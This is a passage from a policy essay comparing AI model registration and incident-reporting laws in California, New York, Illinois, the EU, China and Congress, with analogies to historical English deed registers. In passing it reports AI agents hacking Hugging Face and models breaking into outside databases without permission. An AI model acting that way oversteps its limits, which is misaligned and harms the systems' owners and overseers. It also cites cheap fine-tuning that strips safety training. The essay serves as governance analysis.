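OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it became law, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required safety testing, annual audits and a way to shut down the most powerful models promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A broader duty to report incidents might have covered the Hugging Face hack. A registry entry for the model would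 have given the state a contact, but in this case the state could easily have found one without it.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), takes a more favourable view of SB 53, calling it a critical first step. The study describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence for later policies. Under the law, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the results, while government bodies check the claims. According to the study, risks that had been hypothetical were documented in the year after the law passed, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

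The law depends on checking, yet they list much that California still has to do. They say the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat basic matters as undecided, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

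Several of the authors probably understand the practical problems better than most outsiders, but they have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote the 2023 registry article with Hadfield and O'Reilly, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is now at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings.

Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. Until then, an outsider can read the transparency reports on developers' websites but has little way of knowing how many incidents developers reported, or how many they should have. In the West Riding register, by contrast, anyone who searched under an owner's name could see which deeds had been filed.

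*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face hack doesn't refute that, since California could keep the approach and widen the definition. But the hack shows that a law can require developers to report and still leave officials without the report they most want.

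California is now considering much stronger measures. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, announced recommendations for compulsory safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, and wider incident reporting. The state would also get the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI that designs its own successors. The announcement does not list a register of models among the recommendations, although Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report. AB 1405, which Newsom signed earlier in 2026, does create a register of AI auditors, and anyone who audits AI systems will have to join it from 2029. Moses points out that the law does not require developers to hire an auditor.

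### Europe's notification and its database

The European Union's AI Act has a filing duty that applies to each model and can begin before training. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will.

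Companies have to plan their compute well ahead, so they will usually know that a model will cross the threshold before it does. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, starting in May. It knows then that the model will cross the threshold, so its notification is due by 15 March, months before the run reaches the threshold at a third of its planned compute.

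The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer can also argue in it that the model is unusual and does not pose systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission learns of a model whose developer has not filed a notification, it can classify the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. It must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The developer keeps a longer technical file, with details of the design, training data and compute, and hands it over when the Commission's AI Office asks.

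The EU AI Act is the closest law in force to the registry that Hadfield and McKernon propose. The company responsible for a model tells the European Commission about it early and by name. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same Act sets up a public database for high-risk systems, which is separate from the notification, though people sometimes confuse the two. The database covers products with certain sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets welfare benefits, whatever the size of the model inside them. Under Article 49, the provider must register itself and the product before putting it on the market. The entry gives the product's purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. Police and border systems go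 into a section the public can't see, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. If a company builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's frontier model, the database records the tool, but the frontier model may have no entry.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the database duty has not yet had much effect. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring an entry from providers that decide their product falls under an exception and is not high-risk, but Parliament and the member states kept the requirement. Without those entries, officials would find it hard to check the companies that had exempted themselves.

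### China's filings

China has two overlapping filing systems, both run by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The older one comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. It applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a phrase broad enough to cover most popular platforms. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must file its name, the algorithm's type and use, and a safety self-assessment. It must then display its filing number on its website or app so users can look up the published summary.

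In August 2023 the Interim Measures for generative AI brought chatbots and similar services into this system and added a security assessment. Regulators have required companies to finish the process before launching public services, although the measures don't explicitly require this. The company applies through the regulator's provincial office, and officials test the service before the national office accepts the filing. A technical standard published in 2024 calls for a list of about 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 500 that the model should refuse. A company that builds an app on a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

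Officials can reject a filing because they dislike a chatbot's answers, so this is really a licensing system. The measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can train a very large model and use it internally for a year without having to file.

### The filings side by side

New York and Illinois have their own versions of California's transparency report, risk summary and incident report, so for those two states the table shows only the disclosure statements. The table also omits the revoked federal order.

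| Filing | Trigger | Who files | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Public or confidential | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model | Frontier developers | Uses, languages, restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | By release | Developer's own website | Public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
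| California internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California incident report | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Confidential | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
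| New York disclosure statement (from January 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Large frontier developers | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Before starting; renewed every two years, or after a change | Office in the Department of Financial Services | List of filers public, contacts confidential | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid charges |
| Illinois disclosure statement (from January 2027) | As in New York | Large frontier developers | As in New York | As in New York, but renewed every year | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | As in New York | As in New York |
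| EU notification of systemic risk | 10²⁵ training operations, reached or expected | Developers of general-purpose models | Evidence about the threshold; any argument against the classification | Two weeks | European Commission | List of models public, filing confidential | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU high-risk database (postponed to December 2027) | Marketing a product for a listed sensitive use | Providers, and public bodies that use the product | Provider, purpose, status, countries | Before marketing or use | Database run by the Commission | Mostly public | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for providers |
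| China, algorithm filing | Algorithm in a service that can influence public opinion | Service providers | Type and use of algorithm, self-assessment | Ten working days after starting | Cyberspace Administration | Summary public | Warning, then suspended updates and 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| China, generative AI filing | Public service that can influence opinion | Service providers | Security assessment, data rules, blocked words, test questions | Before launch, in practice | Provincial, then national Cyberspace Administration | Names of services public | Order to correct, then suspension |

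### What stays valid without a filing

Unlike the Middlesex Act, none of these laws takes a right from someone who fails to file and gives it to a rival. A missing filing usually leads to a fine or an order.

New York and Illinois have filing rules similar to the deed Acts, but missing a filing doesn't affect ownership. Both states require a developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes hands. Suppose a developer sells a model on 1 March 2027 for $3 billion, and nobody renews the statement until 1 June. The buyer still owns the model, but if the state discovers the lapse and holds a hearing, it can charge $1,000 a day, or $92,000 for the 92 days. If the developer also sold a copy of the weights to someone else in April, the law would give neither buyer priority over the other.

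Although the law bans operating without a statement, neither statute expressly lets the office that receives the statements switch off a model. A company that ignored the ban for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large". The attorney general might seek up to $1 million more for failing to send a required document. New York's attorney general also has a general power to ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, and a court order would worry a developer far more than the daily penalty.

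A customer who uses a model from a developer that hasn't filed breaks neither law, because the ban applies only to large frontier developers. New York courts have been wary of letting customers refuse to pay on the ground that a contract was illegal. In *Rosasco Creameries v. Cohen* (1937), a milk dealer without the required state licence sold milk to other dealers, who refused to pay. The state's highest court let the seller recover the price, because the statute had its own penalties and contained no provision denying payment to unlicensed dealers. The same is true of the RAISE Act, so a developer that hasn't filed a statement could probably still collect payment.

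People injured by a model would gain little from the missing statement either. Neither law creates a private right to sue over a violation. An injured person could still sue for negligence, but would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, and a missing list of shareholders is unlikely to have caused it.

California does offer developers a legal advantage, but for getting an audit. Under SB 813, another law that Newsom signed in 2026, the state will approve independent organisations to assess AI models. If someone sues a developer that used one of these organisations, the assessment is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses quotes the law. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for approving them. Audits remain voluntary, so the law depends on developers wanting better evidence for a future lawsuit. That incentive is closer to a Middlesex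 buyer's than anything in SB 53, although nobody else can take the advantage by getting an audit first.

Europe's notification duty has no such effect. A developer that fails to notify the Commission still owns its model, and the Act does not cancel its contracts. The Commission can fine the developer and, after further steps, require it to restrict or withdraw the model. But an AI registry could copy one of the rules for the high-risk database. Under Article 26, a public authority that finds that a high-risk product is missing from the database must not use it. If a city wants software to assess benefit claims and sees that the vendor has not registered it, the vendor loses the contract until it registers, even if no regulator has noticed the omission.

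This is a limited form of buyer verification, a legal duty on customers to check that a model is registered before using it. The rule applies only to public bodies. The article sets out what an authority must do if it finds that a product is unregistered, but does not expressly require it to check, so a lazy official may not. No city has yet had to turn down a product under the rule, because its start has been postponed to December 2027. Once it starts, it should give some evidence of whether buyers check.

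China puts much of the burden of checking on companies that distribute apps. In August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store and told developers that such services needed a licence. An app that cannot reach customers loses its income even if no official investigates it. The measures also let the regulator arrange technical blocking of foreign services.

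In China, a contract with the provider of an unfiled service would probably still be valid. Article 153 of the Civil Code voids transactions that violate mandatory provisions of laws and administrative regulations, with some exceptions. The algorithm and generative AI rules are departmental rules, which rank below both. So even where a service cannot lawfully launch without a filing, failing to file mostly doesn't change the parties' rights against each other.

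### Bills in Congress

Several proposals for a federal law were circulating in late 2026, but none had passed. Officials would learn a good deal from the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), but a company could pass an audit and report its incidents without registering each of its models.

The Senate draft reported in September comes closer to a registration duty. It would let officials block a launch, but they could do so only if they knew about it beforehand, so developers would in practice have to tell them about each model. Another bill would create an AI Safety Board, which could keep a compulsory register only if Congress also required developers to file with it.

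Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which leaked in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence to test models. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and it would rewrite it. If the override covered the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and Congress did not replace them with another filing duty, the government could know less about who is building frontier models than it would under state law.

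Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the filing duties in New York and Illinois begin.

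## Defining the thing to be registered

A deed had to identify the land it transferred. This was usually easy, because a field in Islington would still be there the following year, between the same neighbours. A frontier model may change every few weeks, and a customer can turn a copy of it into something the developer never tested. New York and Illinois avoid this problem by asking companies to describe themselves. A registry of models has to define what counts as one model and how much that model can change before it needs a new filing.

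### Runs, models, versions, deployments and agents

The deed offices registered transactions, and the land appeared only as part of the description. A record that A sold a field to B on 1 March 1710 therefore stayed accurate whatever happened to the field later.

An AI registry could also record events, such as the start of a large training run. That would alert officials before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but a developer could avoid filing by splitting the run. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the developer could spend 6 × 10²⁵, stop, and start a second run of the same size from the saved weights. Neither run would reach the threshold, although the finished model would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this by counting, as a general rule, all the compute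 that contributed to a model's capabilities.

The table compares training runs with four other things that developers could register. An agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, plans how to carry it out, and acts on the plan with tools such as email or a web browser.

| Unit | What filings would show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Who is using a great deal of compute, before the model exists | The finished model's abilities; cheap changes to existing weights |
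| Model | Each developer's main products and their test results | Changes after filing; who uses the model |
| Version | Which weights were in use on the day of an accident | Who was using them |
| Deployment | Who relies on a model, and for what | Models in storage, which thieves could still steal |
| Agent | Who answers for a particular purchase or contract | Models that people use without agents |

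Registering every version of a model would create too much paperwork for officials. McKernon and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020 as a set of eight models. The largest had roughly a thousand times as many weights as the smallest, and OpenAI offered only some of the eight to the public. By September 2024, at least fifty models could have been called GPT-3. A registry of models might have had one entry for all of them, while a registry of versions might have had fifty.

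Registering deployments would produce even more entries. If a developer has 100,000 business customers and each uses the model for two purposes, the registry would receive 200,000 filings about one model. It is also hard to say when internal use becomes a deployment. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a service the company sells or that affects people's rights. A model that only helps its developer's researchers might not qualify, even if it is the company's most capable model.

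### Registering agents so that someone can be sued

Hadfield makes a separate case for registering agents. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who proposed testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might commission market research, sign contracts with suppliers, rent a warehouse, hire people and set prices. Suppose a supplier delivers $40,000 of goods and the agent never pays. The supplier has a contract but may know only the other side's email address. To sue, it needs a defendant, an address for the legal papers, and a court with power over the defendant.

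In mid-2025 this problem was still mostly theoretical. OpenAI's Operator agent could buy groceries only after the user entered a name and card details, so the shop knew who was paying. AI companies want agents that can work for days without this kind of help.

Company registration already solves this problem for businesses, and Hadfield describes two ways to do something similar for agents. If the law makes the user or the developer liable for what an agent does, the register only has to link the agent to that person or business. Alternatively, legislators could make agents legal persons, able to own property and to sue and be sued. The register would then also record each agent's assets, and the agent would need enough money or insurance to pay a judgment. She thinks there is a reasonable chance that legislators will choose the second option if agents become as independent as their developers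 hope, because tracing every deal back to a user would be expensive and users could not foresee much of what their agents did.

Making the user or developer liable seems the safer place to start. An agent with legal personality and no assets would protect its user from creditors much as a shell company does, and legislators would have to set minimum asset requirements before anyone could trust such agents. Private identification schemes already exist or are in development, but as Hadfield points out, they can bind only their members. A person injured or defrauded by an agent may never have joined.

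Companies are also much easier to count than agents. A company usually lasts for years, whereas a user might start 500 copies of an agent in the morning and shut them all down by lunch. It would make more sense to register the person who runs the agents and have every copy carry that person's number. British garages already do something similar with trade plates, moving one set between the cars they are testing or delivering.

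An agent register would help the unpaid supplier, but officials would learn little from it about frontier models, because the user could switch the agent from one developer's model to another's overnight without changing who was liable for the contract. It also wouldn't help much against agents that break the law outright. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were not trying to make a contract, and an agent that breaks into a computer is unlikely to give its registration number. A government that wants to know about powerful models therefore still needs to register the models or the training runs.

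### How compute thresholds age

Compute thresholds are convenient because developers can calculate the figure in advance, but the European Commission admits that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A model that can only turn speech into text could take 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the amount at which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose.

Thresholds also go out of date. Suppose a certain capability takes C operations today, and better methods divide that figure by g every year. After t years the capability takes C/gᵗ operations. If g is 3 and the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then match a model that has to register today without having to file.

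In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. At that rate, the model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate comes from tests of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, which is only indirectly related to a skill like hacking. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues used a wider set of tests and found faster progress, though their result was broadly consistent with the earlier work.

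Lowering the threshold every year would eventually bring a large number of small models into the registry, most of them harmless and far behind the frontier. At one halving every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to about 2 × 10²³ after six years. A university group would pass that by training a model with 7 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens.

Whether the threshold should fall at all depends on its purpose. If officials worry that a model could help somebody make a virus, the danger is the same however many better models exist, so the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to track the most advanced models, it should rise as developers spend more. Hadfield's threshold is the second kind because she wants it to mark the limit of what the government knows. European law is also closer to the second kind, since it defines high-impact capabilities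 as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes this necessary.

McKernon and colleagues say that officials will have to keep changing their thresholds, but a single general threshold can't go up and down at the same time. A registry could have a general threshold that rises with the frontier and use tests for particular dangers. Those tests would have to be reliable, and in 2024 McKernon and colleagues thought they were not.

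Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, makes compute an even worse guide. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁶ operations training a large model that uses 500 billion weights for each token. The model then writes a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 10²⁴ operations at two per weight per token. The developer spends another 8 × 10²⁴ operations training a small model on that text. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the European threshold, because developers must count the compute used to write private training text but not the compute used to train the model that wrote it. This is convenient for developers, who may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model, but it leaves out most of the work the small model benefits from.

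### One model and five events

When a hypothetical model called Heron must be registered depends on the kind of rule. Under a compute rule, its developer files before training it with at least 10²⁶ operations, and again if later training raises the total by 20%. An outsider who modifies Heron must also file if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Under a capability rule, somebody files when Heron scores at least 50% on an official test of breaking into computer networks, and again when the score rises by a fifth. Under a use rule, somebody files before using Heron for a listed purpose, such as deciding which emergency patients doctors should see first.

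Heron's developer publishes the weights after the update in the second row.

| Event | Compute rule | Capability rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and it scores 40% | File | No filing | No filing |
| The developer trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it scores 70% | No filing, since the total rises by 15% | File | No filing |
| A customer trains it on patient records with 5 × 10²² operations and uses it to sort emergency patients | No filing | No filing, unless the score rises to 84% | File |
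| A software company merges it with its own model, which took 9 × 10²⁵ operations | File, if the other model's training counts | No filing, unless the score rises to 84% | No filing |
| A company abroad downloads the weights and runs them unchanged | No filing | No filing | File only if it offers a listed use in the registering country |

No event requires a filing under all three rules. The update that makes Heron dangerous is too small to trigger the compute rule, and the hospital system, whose mistakes could kill somebody, requires a filing only under the use rule. The capability rule requires a filing for the dangerous update only if someone runs the test. A customer that has spent a week training a model on patient records is unlikely to check whether the model has become better at hacking.

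The one-third test for outsiders comes from the Commission's guidelines. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the use of more than a third of the original training compute. Heron's training compute after its update totals 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is about 7.7 × 10²⁵, or 1,500 times what the hospital customer used.

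Often a modifier won't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A company that couldn't find or estimate Heron's compute would become a provider after 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is odd, because the same modification would fall far below the limit if the developer had published its figures.

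The Commission set the threshold as a fraction, not a fixed number of operations, because training on the same amount of new text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would have allowed much heavier changes to small models than to large ones. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the new model's risks. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

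The test rightly exempts thousands of small businesses, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish took models that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and removed most of that training for less than $200. This took far less than a third of the original compute, so the test would miss it. A registry could instead require anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result to file, whatever it cost. People who do this to commit crimes would ignore the rule, but a company that offers such models openly might comply.

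A merger is harder to classify. Averaging two sets of weights takes very little compute, so the software company could argue that its modification used almost none. But the Commission counts the compute behind both sets of weights toward a merged model's total, and the one-third test uses the same definition of training compute. The 9 × 10²⁵ operations behind the company's own model therefore probably count, which would make the company a provider.

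The Commission says explicitly that the test does not apply to the original developer, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first long stretch of training that gives it general abilities, and anything the developer later does to it counts as part of the same model. Heron's developer could double the model's training compute after release, and the Commission would still consider it the same model. The developer would have to update its technical file and continue to assess the risks, but the public list could still show the same name. This makes sense for deciding who has legal duties, because the developer already has them, but it is less useful for officials who want to learn from the register that Heron has changed.

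It can be unclear who changed a model. Many customers train models through the developer's online service and never receive the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If that makes the developer responsible, the customer's version counts as part of the same model.

Copies abroad limit what any national register can record. If Heron's developer uploads the weights to a public website, European law holds the developer responsible as the provider, not the website. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding use in Europe, in which case a company that builds Heron into a product and sells it there becomes the provider. Officials then have someone in Europe to hold responsible, but they still don't know how many people elsewhere have the weights. An entry can record little more than that the weights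 are public and when the developer published them.

### When to file again

In 2025, Anthropic released seven models on six dates, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The shortest gap between releases was 16 days. A registry of versions would have needed seven entries from Anthropic alone, not counting unannounced changes or models that only its staff could use. The Commission's approach might have required fewer, because some of the seven may have come from the same pre-training run, but Anthropic does not publish enough about its training for outsiders to know.

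McKernon and colleagues would reduce the paperwork by letting developers register families of models. The American drug regulator similarly accepts one registration for medicines that have the same active ingredient and differ only in strength. The entry for a family would describe its most capable member, measured by size, compute, amount of training data and particular dangerous abilities. A new version would need a full filing only if it beat the previous best by about 20% on one of these measures. Otherwise the developer would just report the new version's name. A model released more than two years after the first registration would have to start a new family, since by then better methods could have made models far more capable at the same size.

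Developers would be tempted to put everything they make into one family. The proposal discourages this by holding every member of a family to the strictest duty that applies to any of them. If one version of Heron needs military-grade security, for example, a small version that runs on a phone would need it too, so the developer would have good reason to register the small one separately.

The 20% rule has a gap. If a developer releases five updates in a year and each adds 15% to the total compute, the total doubles, but no update needs a full filing because none exceeds the previous version by 20%. Officials could close the gap by measuring every update against the last full filing. The developer would then have to file at the second update, which would bring the increase to 32%.

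The twice-yearly checks would apply even to developers that had released nothing. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports, like those the Commerce Department had proposed, would create constant work and reveal little more about safety. Two checks a year seem enough for contact details and security arrangements, which change slowly, but would be too infrequent for tracking new models. If checks in January and July had been the only reports, officials would not have learned about Anthropic's last four models of 2025 until January 2026, so the short notice giving each new version's name is worth keeping.

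### The Land Registry Act and exact boundaries

A registrar might want to define every AI model precisely. Parliament tried that with land in the *Land Registry Act 1862*, which set up a voluntary national register of titles. An owner had to supply "an exact Description of the Lands", and the registrar could investigate their area and boundaries. The entry normally needed a map. Before completing it, the registrar had to send the description to the occupier of every adjoining property and to any landlord of that occupier, then wait at least three months for objections.

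Lord Hoffmann described the result in *Alan Wibberley Building Ltd v Insley*, a case about a strip of garden in Staffordshire, reported in Estates Gazette. A royal commission found in 1870 that buyers had usually been content to take land as the seller had held it, without asking exactly where it ended. The doubtful strips were rarely worth much, but the Act made owners settle the boundaries, which sometimes meant serving an enormous number of notices. Neighbours who received one worried about what they might lose, and the commission complained that disputes were "forced upon neighbours who only desire to remain at peace".

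Few owners registered. HM Land Registry's *1862 Act Register* puts the number of properties at almost 2,000. Fetherstonhaugh (2019), in *Introduction to the English Experience of Land Registration*, counts only 118 titles by 1885, but HM Land Registry holds the register's 272 volumes, so its figure is more likely to be right. Either number is tiny for England and Wales. Howell attributes this partly to the requirement for exact boundaries. Registration was also voluntary, and owners who chose it had to prove a title that a court would approve.

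Parliament stopped requiring exact boundaries for land registration in 1875. Since then, the line on the registry's plan has normally shown only a boundary's general position, and it may be unclear which side owns a hedge. The *Land Registration Act 2002* keeps this rule but lets owners apply to have the exact line fixed. If neighbours disagree, a court can examine the hedge. The 1875 change was not enough to make registration popular, and Parliament had to try again in 1897. An AI registry with easy forms could also stay empty if developers had no other reason to file.

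Some kinds of precision are much easier to achieve for AI than for land. Within minutes, a computer can calculate a fingerprint, a short code that identifies a file of weights exactly. But the fingerprint changes completely if the developer alters a single weight. It can show that two companies have identical copies of Heron, but if the weights change between Monday and Friday, it can't show whether Heron is still the same model.

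Requiring developers to settle that question before filing would be a serious mistake. Officials might demand a full list of every model and dataset that had contributed to Heron, then ask the owners of each whether they objected. This would prompt some owners to raise grievances they had not considered before, as the neighbours did in the 1860s. The registry could instead accept a general description and ask for exact details after an accident. The Commission already accepts compute estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold. Arguing about such cases would take time that officials could spend on models a hundred times larger.

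### Describing assets that keep changing

Lenders have long needed to describe property that changes from day to day. If a bank lent to a shoe shop against its stock and took a separate mortgage on every pair of shoes, the shop would need new documents for each delivery and the bank's permission for each sale. The floating charge, which English courts accepted in the 1870s, avoids this. It covers a whole class of property, including shoes the shop has not yet bought, and lets the shop keep selling them. If the shop defaults, the charge "crystallises", or becomes fixed on the stock the shop has at that moment, and the shop can no longer sell that stock freely. One registration covers all of this, but an unregistered charge is void against other creditors.

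A developer could register Heron in the same way, as "the training run that began on 1 March 2027 and every model we make from it". The entry would cover new versions automatically. After a serious accident, officials could order the developer to name every version in use, perhaps within two days, and to keep a copy of each one. Officials would get exact information when they needed it, without the developer having to supply it every fortnight.

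American lenders can describe property even more simply. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on secured loans that the states have adopted, a lender can write just "all assets" in its public notice. The notice normally lapses after five years unless the lender renews it during the last six months. Lenders renew the claims that still matter to them, and the rest expire without any work by officials. An AI entry would need to expire much sooner, and a six-month term would fit the twice-yearly checks that McKernon and colleagues want.

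The next lender learns very little from a notice that covers "all assets." The notice still works because that lender can ask the borrower for details and refuse to lend until it gets them. Officials running an AI registry would have no loan to withhold, so they would need a legal power to demand details and enough staff to use it. If they never asked, a developer could comply for years with an entry that revealed almost nothing about its models.

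Article 9 also has a rule that would suit merged models. If a baker borrows from one lender against flour and from another against eggs, then bakes both into cakes, each lender's claim carries over to the cakes. If both lenders have filed and there isn't enough money to pay them in full, they share what there is in proportion to the value of the flour and the eggs. A registry could similarly treat a merged model as belonging to both parents' entries, and require the company that made it to name both parents. It could do the same for a model distilled from another.

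These rules don't handle copying well. When the shop sells a pair of shoes, money replaces them, so the bank doesn't mind losing its claim on the shoes. When a developer publishes Heron's weights, it still has Heron, and so does everyone who downloads it. The developer's entry can cover what the developer makes from the weights, but it can't bind a stranger who never agreed to anything, unless the law requires that stranger to file too.

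Lapsing causes trouble for the same reason. A lender lets its notice lapse once the borrower has repaid the loan, which ends the claim. But a developer may lose interest in Heron while thousands of other people still run it. The registry should therefore close an entry only when the developer certifies that it has withdrawn the model and that nobody else has the weights. A developer that has published the weights can never certify this, so its entry would have to stay open.

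## Setting what a filing says, how it is indexed and who may read it

The entry for a published model may stay open for decades, so officials who never met the developer will have to understand it. The deed offices needed very little text. A Middlesex memorial usually filled less than a page of the register, according to Darlington, and the parties could leave out the price.

### What the buyer brought to the office

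According to Wilson, the Middlesex Act required a memorial to give the date of the deed and the names, occupations and addresses of the parties and witnesses, and to describe the land and its parish in much the same terms as the deed. The seller or the buyer signed and sealed the memorial on parchment in front of two witnesses, one of whom had to have witnessed the deed too. Wilson thought Parliament intended this last requirement as a protection against forgery.

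Suppose B had filed promptly after buying the field in Islington. B would have taken the memorial and the deed to the office, where the witness would have sworn that both signatures were genuine. The registrar would then have written and signed a certificate on the deed, giving the day and hour of filing and the book, page and number of the entry. Courts accepted this certificate as proof of registration. B would have taken the deed home, while the office kept the memorial and copied it into the register.

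The time of filing could decide who kept the land, so the Irish Act required the registrar to enter memorials in the order he received them (Irish Statute Book). In practice, several clerks seem to have worked on different books at once, which left the books out of sequence, according to Walsh (2025) in *Introduction to the Memorials and Transcription Books at the Registry of Deeds*. But this did not affect priority, because each memorial had its own number and a note of when it was registered.

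The parties did not have to disclose what the buyer had paid, or even whether the deed was a sale or a mortgage. Landowners disliked letting their neighbours know they had borrowed, and Wilson wrote of a "great repugnance" to exposing mortgages. He complained that Middlesex lawyers put more into their memorials than the Act required. They often omitted the price of a sale, but they nearly always identified a mortgage and gave its value. Wilson thought a memorial only had to alert buyers that a deed existed. In his view, a buyer who found an unfamiliar deed on the register should ask to see it, and was to blame if he didn't.

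Darlington, a historian who studied the same registers, made the opposite complaint, that it is sometimes hard to tell from a memorial whether the owner sold the land or only mortgaged it. The London Archives also warns that clerks did not always copy restrictions on how the land could be used. A short memorial suited buyers, who could refuse to pay until the seller produced the deed, but it was much less useful to anyone who could not insist on seeing the deed.

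A memorial was also a poor backup. Wilson points out that the Middlesex Act did not make the register evidence of a lost deed. In the North Riding, an owner could file the whole deed, and a certified copy would then serve as evidence if fire destroyed the original.

### Searching under a name

In Howell's West Riding example of 1865, the buyer followed the sellers' names back about sixty years, then looked for anything the current owner had sold or mortgaged since buying the land in 1840.

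The alphabetical index made this fairly quick. Six volumes cover the whole nineteenth century, and the archive that now holds them compares them to a telephone directory. The search took longer if the seller had a common name, or was a builder with many plots in the same town, because the buyer had to work out which entries concerned the right land.

Howell adds that the buyer could usually rely on the 1840 purchase alone. Once the owner had been in possession for twenty years, the law barred older claims, so gaps in the early records gradually stopped mattering. Gaps in an AI registry would keep mattering, because thousands of people might still be running a model years after its developer failed to register it.

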